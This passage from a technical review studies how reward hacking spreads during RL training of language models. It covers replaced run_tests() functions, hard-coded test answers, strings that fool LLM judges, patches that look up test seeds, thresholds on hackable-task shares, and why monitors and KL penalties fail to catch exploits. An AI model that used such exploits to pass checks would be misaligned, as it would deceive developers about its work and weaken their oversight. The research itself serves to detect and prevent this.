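A simpler explanation is that the runs were too short. Each run had 100 groups of eight games, or 800 games, whereas the model in the LeetCode environment wrote 20,000 to 26,000 programs before it hacked regularly. Seven failures in runs this short, with one seed each, are weak evidence about whether the exploit would eventually have spread.

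The model was capable of the exploit. When the researcher fine-tuned it on games by a scripted player that collected tiles, its average tile reward rose from about 0.39 to 0.521, and its solve rate fell to 12.5%. As in *Countdown-Code*, fine-tuning on examples of the exploit taught it to the model when GRPO alone had not.

### Wrong programs that share no trick

Some verifier errors persist without spreading, even though training rewards them from the start. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied ordinary wrong programs that happen to pass weak tests. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. A stronger suite, with about a hundred tests per problem, identified the errors. Zhang trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps using GRPO, with groups of eight, no KL penalty, and five seeds per model.

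The conditions for amplification were present. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the stronger tests, so all the positive advantage in those groups went to programs that failed them. Even so, the share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests stayed flat in two models and fell slightly in the third. In the main model, it averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change within the noise. It did not grow when training was extended to 800 steps either.

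These errors probably failed to spread because they had little in common. On the task that produced the most errors, Zhang confirmed that 55 rewarded programs were wrong, and all 55 were different. A mistake in one string-handling function passes only the tests that miss it, whereas a replaced run_tests() works on every problem, so reinforcing it on one can help on all the others. The untrained models also made most of the recurring errors, so training seems to have preserved existing mistakes without teaching a new strategy.

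The result has limits. Some programs that failed the stronger suite were correct, because some of the extra tests were faulty. After excluding such cases, Zhang confirmed that about 48% of the rewarded failures in the main model were wrong. The number of wrong programs can also grow as the pass rate rises, even if their share of rewarded programs stays constant. And the models were small, so a larger one might find a shortcut that works across many weak test suites, such as hard-coding the examples in the prompt.

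## How a few hackable tasks spread the behaviour to others

Training on any problem updates the same parameters, so reinforcing an exploit on one problem changes the model's answers to the others. The spread of hacking in the run_tests() environment depended on this. By the time the model hacked regularly, it had trained on each problem only once or twice, and at the starting rate only 1.4% of groups of sixteen answers contain an exploit. If each problem had needed its own exploit, training could have affected only a few per cent of them by then. The trained models also hacked most of the separate test problems, on which no exploit had earned them a reward.

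### Why an exploit carries over more easily than an algorithm

Suppose an update reinforces rollout y on problem x, with advantage A. For a small step, the log-probability of an answer y′ to a different problem x′ changes in proportion to

A · [ ∇ log π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y′ | x′) ]

The bracket contains the dot product of two directions in parameter space, which is large and positive when a step that makes y more likely also makes y′ more likely. A program that returns 0 and defines an empty run_tests() is nearly the same text whatever the puzzle, so reinforcing it on one puzzle should make it more likely on most of the others. A correct program for the binary puzzle, which tries all six orders of three numbers, has much less in common with one that finds the shortest route through a maze. Reinforcing correct programs improves general coding skill, but each new problem still needs its own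 algorithm.

The formula does not include the verifier for x′, so an exploit also becomes more likely on problems whose verifiers would reject it, at least until the model tries it there and fails.

### A mix of hackable and sound tasks

Suppose a share s of the tasks is hackable and the rest are sound, so their verifiers reject the exploit. The model can't distinguish the two kinds, so it tries the exploit with the same probability p on every task, and a single logit sets p.

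If the model never solves anything honestly, every rollout on a sound task fails and every advantage there is zero. Only the hackable tasks move the logit, and the centred growth law from the two-behaviour model becomes

dp/dt = s · p²(1 − p)²

When only 10% of tasks are hackable (s = 10%), an exploit that starts at a rate of 0.09% earns its first reward after about 43 steps of 256 rollouts on average, instead of 4.3 when every task is hackable. Each rewarded exploit raises the logit as much as before, but there are a tenth as many, so takeoff also takes ten times as long. For a rare exploit with starting rate p₀, takeoff time scales as 1/(s·p₀), so an exploit that works on a tenth of the tasks spreads about as slowly as one that works on all of them but is ten times rarer at the start.

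Tasks that the model can neither solve nor hack only dilute the exploit's effect on training. Dynamic sampling removes even this protection, because it discards groups in which every attempt fails and refills the batch with groups that contain a rewarded exploit.

Sound tasks that the model *can* solve oppose the exploit. A rollout that tries the exploit there fails while others in its group pass, so it receives a negative advantage. Let g be the probability that an honest attempt passes a sound task, and suppose that honest attempts never pass the hackable ones. With centred advantages,

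dp/dt = [ s − (1 − s)g ] · p²(1 − p)²

The exploit spreads only if s exceeds g/(1 + g). This threshold is one third when honest attempts pass half the time and 9% when they pass a tenth of the time.

Other estimators give different thresholds because they weight a lone success and an ordinary failure differently. The table shows the average advantage of a rare exploit in groups of sixteen, assuming honest attempts pass half the time on sound tasks. The last two columns give the share of hackable tasks at which the exploit's gains and losses balance.

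| Estimator | Exploit on a hackable task | Exploit on a sound task | Break-even share, g = 50% | Break-even share, g = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | 0.94 | −0.47 | 33% | 9% |
| GRPO | 3.75 | −0.94 | 20% | 7% |
| MaxRL | 15 | −1.00 | 6% | 5% |

GRPO gives a lone success a large advantage, so an exploit can spread from a smaller share of hackable tasks. But its advantage on those tasks shrinks as it becomes common, and under GRPO it can settle at an intermediate level. With exact normalization and g = 50%, the exploit settles at p = s²/(1 − 2s), where s is the share of hackable tasks and p is the share of rollouts that try the exploit. If 30% of tasks are hackable, the model would end up trying the exploit in about 22% of rollouts, and a complete takeover would need s above roughly 41%. Under the centred rule, the share of hackable tasks needed for the exploit to spread stays the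 same as the exploit becomes more common, so it either takes over or dies out.

These figures assume honest skill stays fixed. They also change if the model can solve the hackable tasks honestly, since the exploit then earns less. If honest attempts pass both kinds of task equally often, the centred condition is s > g, meaning the exploit must pass more often than an honest attempt.

The most important assumption is that the model can't tell which tasks are hackable. If the prompt reveals which verifiers are weak, the model can learn to exploit those and solve the remaining tasks properly. Failed exploits on tasks with sound verifiers then no longer discourage the exploit where it works.

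### Experiments that change the share

No published experiment appears to vary only the share of hackable tasks. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that consists only of "{" or "Thought process:". A judge accepts each string on some problems and rejects it on others, so the string's acceptance rate serves as its share of hackable tasks, s.

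The starting model almost never wrote these strings. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers matched any of fourteen known patterns, so the researchers fine-tuned it to produce the patterns at rates between 0.3% and 4%. They then calculated each pattern's exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training, by multiplying its measured frequency by its acceptance rate and by the 256 rollouts in a step.

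A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test answers that used it, were wrong and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 of the 21 main runs that used hard problems and seeded patterns. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. Acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first pattern in six of these runs, and frequency alone in two. The time to exploitation was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure, as the 1/(s·p₀) rule predicts.

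One comparison varies little besides s, because two judges scored runs that began from the same fine-tuned models. The first judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the second accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, models exploited the first judge in all three runs and the second in only one.

In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited within 300 steps. This probably reflects the length of the runs rather than a real threshold. Each exploited pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before it counted as exploited, and a pattern that earns one reward every few steps can't collect that many in 300 steps unless it grows quickly. In a smaller set of runs, patterns with exposures of 0.89 to 1.46 took over after another pattern had spread. The run_tests() exploit, in a different environment and with a different model,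 started with an exposure of at most 0.23 and took over within about 100 steps. The 1.92 figure therefore doesn't carry over to other set-ups, which agrees with Prime Intellect's view that rare hacks are slow to spread but not safe.

The runs also support the condition that an exploit must outperform honest attempts. On easy problems, where the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of all answers, no pattern was exploited in any of twelve runs, even at exposures up to 9.4. On hard problems, those judges accepted only 19% to 23% of answers. The easy and hard problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

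Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) made a direct but much coarser comparison in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B in the Countdown-Code environment with either all or half of the prompts hackable. In the mixed setting, the other prompts stated that the grader would ignore any changes to the test file. When every prompt was hackable and nothing restrained the model, two of three runs collapsed, and the average ability to solve the game honestly fell far below its starting level. When only half were hackable, the model could learn to hack those prompts and still improve at the game. Two settings are too few to locate a threshold, and the theoretical model above predicts no threshold when the mix is clearly labelled.

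Ward and colleagues also trained a very small model on a sorting task without the instruction that marked sound prompts. The only cue left was a subtle one, the position of the largest number. The model tried the hack on both kinds of prompt and never learned to sort. It had no honest successes on the sound prompts, so the group comparison provided no training signal on them.

Sound tasks also don't discourage an exploit that never comes up in them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that had first learned to follow a written set of principles, including never to game an evaluation. Every coding environment in the run was hackable. Filling about a quarter of each step with conversational questions about the principles didn't reduce hacking. Those questions contained no tests to tamper with, so they never produced a failed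 exploit that the update could discourage. To discourage an exploit, a developer would need sound tasks where the model is likely to try the same exploit and that it can often solve.

### Which problems influence the others

SimHack, the simulator fitted to real training runs, also estimates how much a correct answer or a hack on one problem shifts the odds of both outcomes on every other problem. A full table of these effects for 992 problems would have nearly four million entries, too many to estimate from a handful of runs. Deng and colleagues instead give each combination of problem and outcome two short lists of numbers, one for how strongly it affects others and one for how strongly it responds to them. The effect of hacking problem A on problem B's hack rate is the dot product of the first list for hacks on A and the second list for hacks on B, scaled by the rollout's advantage.

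The researchers then ranked problems by how much reinforcing a hack on each one raises hacking elsewhere. The top problem is to count the ways to colour a grid. The program shown for it returns the printed answers for the three example inputs and 0 for anything else. The second problem is to find the fewest copy and paste operations needed to produce n letters. Its program returns n, which is right when n is prime but wrong for most other numbers. The third program reverses a list of strings and joins them, ignoring most of the task.

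Deng and colleagues present all three as shortcuts or hard-coding, but only the first is clearly a lookup table, and the other two could be simple mistakes. The ranking is also uncertain. In the main test of SimHack, all ten reference runs used the same random order of problems. If the ranking rests on similar runs, the same problems always appeared together, and only chance differences in their outcomes could separate their effects. Training without the top-ranked problems would be a good test of the ranking, but the runs the researchers describe in detail change only the problem order and settings such as the learning rate.

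Shared influence helps explain why clear hard-coding came to dominate in the environment with visible examples, although ordinary wrong code that passed those examples was more common at first. A given mistaken algorithm usually passes on just one of the 950 problems, while the pattern "if the input is this example, return the printed answer" works on nearly all of them. Even if mistaken programs earn more total reward at first, that reward is spread over hundreds of unrelated mistakes, whereas every hard-coded program reinforces the same habit.

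### Carrying the same exploit to new tasks

An exploit can spread through the training problems without affecting other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested for wider spread with HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. They showed their models up to three tests per problem, kept the rest hidden, and used a language model to flag programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. The hack rate is the share of flagged programs among those that passed the visible tests.

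| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning and GRPO on Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |

For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after GRPO, so most of the increase came from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating the cheating examples in the fine-tuning data. The researchers saw the same pattern at lower rates on LeetCode problems. The rate counts only programs that pass the visible tests, so it can also rise when a model becomes less able to pass them honestly.

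Ward and colleagues found large transfer too, using versions of HumanEval and LeetCode that closely imitate the two-file format of Countdown-Code. After unrestrained training on Countdown-Code, Qwen3-8B replaced the tests with ones that always pass in 26.3% of its HumanEval answers, up from 0.5%. A copy trained only on LeetCode problems without a loophole never did so. The hacking therefore seems to come from the rewards in Countdown-Code rather than from further training in general, although the two copies trained on different tasks.

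The spread of hacking depended heavily on the prompt format. Ward and colleagues took a model trained with their own countermeasure, before the step that removes the learned hack, and tested it on five prompts less similar to those used in training. On four of them, the hack rate stayed within about two percentage points of its starting level. On the fifth, which showed the tests but did not allow the model to edit them, the model kept hard-coding answers. The hacking that transfers so easily to a new benchmark may partly be a response to a familiar prompt.

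Khursheed and colleagues also found uneven transfer in gpt-oss-20b itself, after training it on hackable multi-turn coding environments. On ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the task so that a program can pass only by cheating, the hack rate rose from 3% to 38% on short programming problems but only slightly on repairs to real software projects. It also rose only slightly on School of Reward Hacks, a set of mostly written tasks whose prompts reveal a flaw in the grading.

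### New kinds of exploit

A model might also learn a general readiness to cheat, which would show up as exploits that training never rewarded. Khalifa and colleagues conclude this from their results on HumanEval. Their Qwen2.5-7B had learned to cheat in Countdown-Code by overriding the test, but the cheating detected on HumanEval was hard-coding. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the criteria for flagging a program covered only copied values and fixed answers, so a program that overrode the tests might not have been counted.

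Ward and colleagues provide a cleaner case, because hard-coding can't earn reward dishonestly in Countdown-Code, where each prompt is a single puzzle with no hidden cases. Yet after unrestrained training in that environment, hard-coding on the LeetCode problems rose from 8.8% to 31.2% of answers. It was already fairly common before training, so the run amplified existing behaviour. The share of hidden tests that the model's programs passed also fell, from 28.7% to 19.5%, and a less able model may rely more on the visible answers.

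EleutherAI tested generalization across a wider range of exploits, using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. It trained models for ten passes on 371 examples of thirteen kinds of exploit, then tested them on thirteen other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each succeeded on about 35% of the new kinds. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen exploited less than 5%. The two models were therefore about equally able to find new exploits, but GPT-OSS used them more readily without being asked.

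This may explain why Qwen 3 models were slow to hack in EleutherAI's reinforcement learning experiments, where each of the 26 kinds of exploit worked on only about 4% of the problems. If reinforcing one kind doesn't encourage the others, the model has to learn each kind from that small share of problems. A model that generalizes across kinds, as GPT-OSS apparently does, would in effect learn from a much larger share.

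However, cheating can spread in Qwen 3 models too. Qwen3-4B came to rely on the exploit in the run_tests() environment, where the same one works on every problem, and Ward and colleagues' Qwen3-8B went on to cheat on other benchmarks. EleutherAI's result is consistent with the narrower claim that these models readily repeat a rewarded exploit on new problems but are less inclined to try unfamiliar ones. Even that claim is tentative, because the main comparison includes only one model from each family.

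Some evidence suggests that reward hacking can spread beyond code. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding rewards raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. But the model in these tests was assigned to find flaws in reward signals, so the result may overstate how much the behaviour spreads when a few hackable tasks slip into ordinary training.

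### How many real tasks are hackable

In the open experiments, researchers usually make every task hackable. Audits of real environments find that a smaller but substantial share of tasks are hackable. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models attack software-repair tasks by writing patches that pass the tests without fixing the problem. On SWE-bench Verified, a patch counted as an exploit only if it also behaved differently from the project's real fix when executed. Without this check, three tasks would have been counted as hackable only because the attacker had reproduced the real fix.

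| Environment | Hackable tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, attacked by Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 49 | 22.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, attacked by Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 or 29 of 49 in each run | 57.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 23 of 100 | 23% |
| R2E-Gym | 2 to 4 of 16 | 13–25% |
| DeepSWE | 9 of 112 | 8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 2 of 62 | 3% |

Rajan also cites an earlier audit that found 323 of 1,968 tasks that use a computer terminal (16%) were hackable. R2E-Gym is a training set, but SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, and the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks were the first in the list and all came from two Python projects. The attackers also saw the tests they had to pass and part of the real fix, which a model in training may not see. Some patches differed from the real fix only on inputs that the task never mentioned. With the stronger attacker, 21.8% of tasks had an exploit that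 failed on a case stated in the task.

The same method can show how often weak tests have rewarded wrong work. Rajan examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests, taken from a public data set used to train a coding agent. About 19% behaved differently from the real fix on a case that the task described, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. In a second training set, the figure was 5.4%. Most of the wrong fixes were probably not deliberate cheats, but one checked for the random seeds used by the tests and looked up the answers in a table.

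These percentages can't be used directly as s in the model above, because s is the share of tasks that accept the *same* exploit. One patch in Rajan's audit set security options only for the exact file names in a test, which would fail on any other task. Another turned off the fix whenever particular test functions were running, an approach that could work on many tasks. An environment where 22% of tasks are hackable in 22 unrelated ways may therefore spread less hacking than one where 5% share a single flaw. Measuring s would require trying each exploit on every task, as Lyu and colleagues did when they tested each of their fourteen strings on a judge across 471 problems.

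## Why pass/fail rewards cannot tell a rare genuine solution from a rare exploit

When a model finally passes a problem it has failed many times, it may have found a solution or cheated, and GRPO gives the answer the same advantage in both cases.

### Two groups with the same rewards

Suppose a model almost never passes either of two LeetCode problems, and each problem gets sixteen rollouts. In both groups, fifteen programs compile but fail. The sixteenth program is the model's first correct solution on one problem, while on the other it passes by replacing run_tests(). Suppose the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing each passing program. Both groups have the same rewards, fifteen of 0.5 and one of 3.5.

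GRPO computes its update from the rewards and from the model's own probabilities for the sampled answers. The correct program and the tampered one have the same reward and the same probability, so any rule that weights answers by reward and probability alone must weight them equally. GRPO gives each an advantage of 3.75. Capping advantages at 2 would reduce both to 2, discarding groups with a single pass would reduce both to zero, and adding a bonus for improbable answers would raise both.

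The problem also arises outside code. A model can derive the answer to a science question, or it can guess an answer and check that it fits. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that a reward for matching the final answer is the same for both methods, and conjectures that this is why models learn to guess. It did not test this by training a model.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested a pass/fail reward on a model that had to say whether an access policy allows or blocks a request and which features of the request decided the outcome. An exact program computed the features that actually decided each outcome. A verifier that checked only the allow-or-block decision scored the worse of two explanations higher 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. Training against this verifier didn't make the explanations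 more faithful. Nearly every answer soon had the right decision, so 137 of the 150 training steps carried no signal.

### Three limits on what the training record reveals

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what a developer can learn from the verifier alone. They assume the developer has a record of every prompt, rollout and reward, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients throughout training. Even this record doesn't show which of the accepted answers are correct. If the verifier accepts 16 different programs, there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible combinations of correct and incorrect programs, and the rewards are consistent with all of them.

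First, no monitor can reliably detect from this record whether the model is exploiting the verifier. Suppose training starts with the same model and the same random numbers in two worlds: a clean one, where every accepted answer is correct, and a hacked one, where some accepted answers are exploits. At each step, the model gets the same prompts and writes the same answers in both worlds, the verifier returns the same rewards, and the optimizer makes the same update, so the next step also starts from identical models. The two records therefore stay identical however long training runs, and a monitor raises an alarm in both worlds or in neither. If it catches 90% of hacked runs, it also raises a false alarm in 90% of the matching clean runs.

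Knowing that some accepted answers are exploits doesn't help to identify them. If a labelling of the accepted answers includes both genuine solutions and exploits, swapping every label gives another labelling that includes both, and the training record is the same under each. If a monitor relies only on this record, any verdict it gives on an answer is right under one labelling and wrong under the other. Its probabilities of error under the two labellings therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

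No correction to the update that is computed from the record can be guaranteed to make exploits rarer without also making genuine solutions rarer. Suppose a correction lowers the probability of a tampered program from 2% to 1% and raises that of a correct one from 2% to 3%. Swapping the labels leaves the record unchanged, so the same correction would then halve the probability of the genuine solution and make the exploit more common. To work under both labellings, a correction would have to make the same program both less likely and no less likely, which is impossible. Moya and colleagues state this limit for the probability of exploits rather than their share of accepted answers, because the share can fall while exploits become more common.

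The third limit also covers KL penalties, since they depend only on the policy and the reference model. A KL penalty bounds how far training can move the exploit's probability from its starting value. For a model that starts with almost no passes, the bound that Moya and colleagues derive is about √(1/(2β)). At β = 0.02 this is 5, which is no constraint because a probability can't change by more than 1. The bound drops below 1 only when β exceeds 0.5, and it applies equally to genuine solutions. If training has already raised the ratio of correct answers to exploits above the reference model's, pulling the policy back towards that model increases errors.

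### What the proofs assume

Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. This assumption simplifies their analysis of corrections, but the limits don't depend on it. If the verifier could reject correct answers, more labellings would fit the record, still including the pairs used in the proofs. The proofs also keep the verifier and the mix of problems fixed, whereas a developer who adds tests halfway through a run adds information about correctness.

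The most important assumption is that the verifier's rewards are the only information anyone has about correctness. Under this assumption, the program that returns 0 and replaces its tests could be the correct one, and the program that tries all six orders of the numbers could be the exploit. Anyone who reads the two programs can rule this out, so Moya and colleagues note that a monitor may still succeed on a particular task.

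These limits follow almost immediately from this assumption, but they are useful because they rule out some tempting remedies. Longer logs, more rollouts and further queries to the same verifier can't guarantee that a monitor will tell a genuine solution from an exploit. A working monitor needs other information, such as an audit of some accepted answers or a belief about what exploits look like.

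### Exploits that look alike

One belief about exploits is that they look alike across problems, while genuine solutions differ. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested how this similarity affects training, using a network small enough to compute the probability of every answer exactly. The network had about 100,000 parameters and multiplied single digits, with 64 problems and 100 possible answers. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one planted wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

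Before training, about 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training lowered this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the share after training averaged 16.0% over ten runs, but the median was about 11% and one run reached 56%. The difference was much clearer under GRPO with groups of eight, where the share fell by about 10 percentage points with separate wrong answers and rose by 66 with a shared one. Giving each problem its own copy of the network almost eliminated the difference.

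Equal advantages can therefore have unequal effects. Problems that reject a wrong answer, like the sound tasks discussed earlier, discourage the model from repeating it, but an exploit that works on every problem is not discouraged in this way.

This similarity only partly indicates which answers are exploits. In the same experiment, the gradients for the fully shared wrong answer had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 across problems, compared with 0.03 for correct answers and 0.02 for wrong answers specific to one problem. A monitor based on this similarity would miss the problem-specific wrong answers, and it might also flag a genuine skill that helps on many problems.

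The researchers repaired the verifier in two ways, removing either the shared wrong answer or an equal number of scattered errors. Removing the shared wrong answer made the model more accurate than removing the scattered errors did, by 8 percentage points at one learning rate and 38 points at a higher one. The verifier's average reward did not reveal this difference, since it was at least 0.973 in all four cases.

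In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compress each answer's gradient into a short vector and sort the vectors into two clusters. On code and logic questions, the method scored about 80% on F1, which combines the share of exploits caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The best alternative scored about 60%. But clustering can't determine which cluster contains the exploits, just as the pass/fail record can't show which answers are exploits, so someone has to inspect a sample. The researchers had strong language models judge sixteen answers from each cluster, and those 32 judgements supply the information about correctness that the rewards lack.

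### Effort, length and visible traces

A monitor could also look for answers that the model reaches after too little reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* cuts off the model's reasoning at several points, forces an answer each time and records how early the verifier would accept one. This method distinguished exploits from genuine solutions with an F1 score near 1 in one mathematics test, but only about 0.6 on code.

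The method needs no labels and queries only the original verifier, but it doesn't contradict the second limit because it relies on two assumptions about correctness: that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem, and that the model didn't cheat before training. The first would fail if the model found a short genuine solution to a problem that used to take it many steps. The second would have failed for Wu and Tang's models, which tried to rewrite the tests from the first training step.

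Length is a worse sign of hacking than effort. In the same study, the length of the reasoning and the drift from the reference model changed in similar ways whether or not a model was hacking. Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded explanations for citing enough features to determine the decision, with no penalty for extra ones. The models learned to exploit this by citing around eight features, sometimes when only three mattered, without making their answers shorter or otherwise unusual in length. The verifier's score rose to 0.94 as the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

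Some exploits leave an obvious trace, such as a replacement run_tests(), but only someone who knows that the model shouldn't supply that function can recognize the exploit. Other exploits leave almost no trace. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, when the verifier accepted any negative number, a model reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of its answer.

### What damping would cost

Without extra information, a developer could still weaken every rare success, for example by discarding groups with a single pass. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, this rule would cut the share of groups of sixteen that reinforce the solution from about one in seven to one in ninety. For an exploit with a rate of 0.09%, the share would fall further, from one in 70 to about one in 10,000. The rule therefore helps when genuine solutions are more common than exploits. It does harm mainly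 on the hardest problems, where genuine solutions may be just as rare.

Learning from those problems is one of the main purposes of this kind of training. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) make this case in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, using proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They treat this verifier as perfect, so every rare success counts as genuine. A user can sample many proofs and keep any that passes, so the important measure is pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds.

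Suppose training multiplies the probability of success by 1.2. For a problem the model solves half the time, pass@1 rises by ten percentage points, but pass@512 was already almost 100%. For a problem it solves once in 512 attempts, pass@1 barely changes, while pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. Training therefore has to reinforce successes that are rare at the start to produce large gains in pass@N.

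### Why GRPO can neglect rare solutions

He and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO does this poorly. They trained a theorem-proving model on 9,600 problems with 32 attempts at each. The trained model did better than the original when both had up to sixteen attempts, but worse when both had several hundred. For the first 800 problems, they ranked the passing proofs in each group by initial probability and checked which had become more likely by the end of training. The proofs that were most probable at the start were the most likely to have become more probable, and the least probable almost never had. They call this rank bias.

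Rank bias is consistent with a lone success getting a large advantage. That advantage is large compared with those of passes in other groups, while rank bias concerns passes in the same group, which all get the same advantage however rare they are.

A rare proof can lose probability even when its advantage is positive. Suppose a model writes one common proof half the time and a rare one 0.1% of the time, with the remaining probability spread over thousands of different failures. Suppose also that a group of 32 samples contains the common proof fifteen times, the rare one once and sixteen failures. Each correct proof has an advantage of 0.98. If every answer has its own logit, the common proof's logit rises by 15 × 0.98 = 14.8 units and the rare one's by 0.98, where a unit is the learning rate divided by the group size. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, normalization lowers every log-probability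 by about 7.4 units, half of the common proof's rise, so the rare proof's log-probability falls by 6.4 units overall.

If the rare proof were the only pass in the group and had no common rival, its advantage would be 5.48 and its log-probability would rise by almost 5.5 units. The result also depends on the failures being varied. If they were all the same wrong proof, making that proof less likely would free enough probability for the rare one to become more likely.

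GRPO can reinforce rare answers only weakly on problems with a common solution and strongly on problems without one, whether those answers are genuine solutions or exploits. The model can therefore lose alternative methods for problems it already solves and learn exploits on hard problems.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives the same tendency for the average GRPO update, which shifts the ratio between two accepted answers towards the more common one, as in the earlier case of an exploit competing with genuine solutions. An answer with a probability far below 1/G is usually missing from the group, so it tends to lose probability to the answers that appear.

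*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) predicts no such steady shift. According to its analysis, GRPO preserves the ratio between two correct answers, and only random drift reduces diversity. The ratio stays fixed if each update multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, as this analysis assumes, but ordinary gradient steps on logits don't work that way. Lochab and colleagues' account is therefore closer to real training, and it better fits the rank bias in the Lean experiments.

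He and colleagues suspect that the bias toward common answers comes from the optimizer, because GRPO's objective doesn't favour them. The worked example is compatible with this, since a single gradient step can favour a common proof even when the objective is neutral.

### Remedies that also help exploits

He et al. tried two remedies for rank bias. The first trains on each batch of proofs for two or three passes instead of one. The common proofs soon reach the clipping limit, so the later updates act mainly on the rare ones. The second, which they call the unlikeliness reward, reduces the reward for passing proofs by up to 25%, with the largest reduction for the most probable ones.

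| Training method | Problems solved during training, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two passes per batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO, three passes per batch | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two passes per batch | 8,065 |

The last four runs also used a stronger KL penalty, 0.10 instead of 0.02. In a separate run, that change alone stopped pass@N from falling but did not improve it much.

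Group size also affects how far training moves a model away from correct solutions that were rare at the start. In *F-GRPO* (2026), this drift was smallest with groups of two, larger with groups of 32 and largest with groups of eight. A group of eight is probably large enough to contain the common solutions to most problems but too small to contain many rare ones. The paper's method gives less weight to problems that the model usually solves. With groups of eight, it matched the pass@256 of ordinary GRPO with groups of 32, but its pass@1 was modestly lower on the mathematics benchmarks closest to its training data.

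These remedies carry little risk from exploits when the verifier is reliable, as Lean is. With a weak verifier, the unlikeliness reward would give a rare exploit about 0.99 and the most common genuine solution 0.75. When only one sample in a group succeeds, the unlikeliness reward changes nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation restores the maximum advantage.

Lochab and colleagues go further and aim to give all accepted answers equal probability. This raised pass@64 on AIME 2024 by up to ten percentage points. But on a problem with four genuine solutions and one exploit, this target would give the exploit 20% of the probability. The same target would also lower the probability of an exploit that already dominated, as long as the model still sampled some genuine solutions.

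Training only on failures would not avoid the trade-off in a model with a separate logit for each answer. No exploit would receive a positive advantage, but making a failure less likely would multiply the probability of every other answer by the same factor, so a rare exploit and an equally rare genuine solution would gain equally. *CoRPO* (2025) does cite evidence that penalizing failures alone improves pass@k for both small and large k, while reinforcing successes alone reduces diversity.

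## Correcting the update when some exploits are caught

A stronger check, such as LeetCode's own test suite, can supply the information about correctness that the verifier's rewards lack. Such checks often take too many resources to run on every rollout, so a developer has to choose which passing rollouts to check and what reward to give the exploits caught.

### Stopping the push or reversing it

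Suppose a group of sixteen contains four exploits that score 3.5 points each and twelve failures that compile and score 0.5 each. Without a correction, each exploit gets an advantage of +1.68 and each failure gets −0.56.

The obvious correction is to give caught exploits the same reward as failures. If the check catches all four exploits, every reward in the group is 0.5 and every advantage is zero, so the update neither reinforces the exploits nor makes them less likely.

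Li and colleagues give caught exploits a lower reward, 2b − a, where a is the reward for a pass and b is the reward for a failure. This is as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it. Here it equals −2.5, so each exploit gets an advantage of −1.68 and each failure gets +0.56, which reverses every advantage. With centred advantages, 2b − a is the only fixed reward that reverses them exactly. When GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, any reward below 0.5 has the same effect in this group, because the division removes the scale. For the same reason, a partial discount has no effect. Caught exploits that earned 1 point instead of 3.5 would still be the best answers in the group and would still get +1.68.

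All of this assumes that the check catches every exploit in the group. The table shows the four exploits' combined advantage when the check catches only some of them. It also includes a third option, removing caught exploits from the group before computing the advantages.

| Exploits caught | Removed from the group | Given the failure reward (0.5) | Given the reflected reward (−2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
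| 0 | 6.71 | 6.71 | 6.71 |
| 1 | 5.80 | 5.58 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.72 | 4.39 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 3.00 | −3.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −6.71 |

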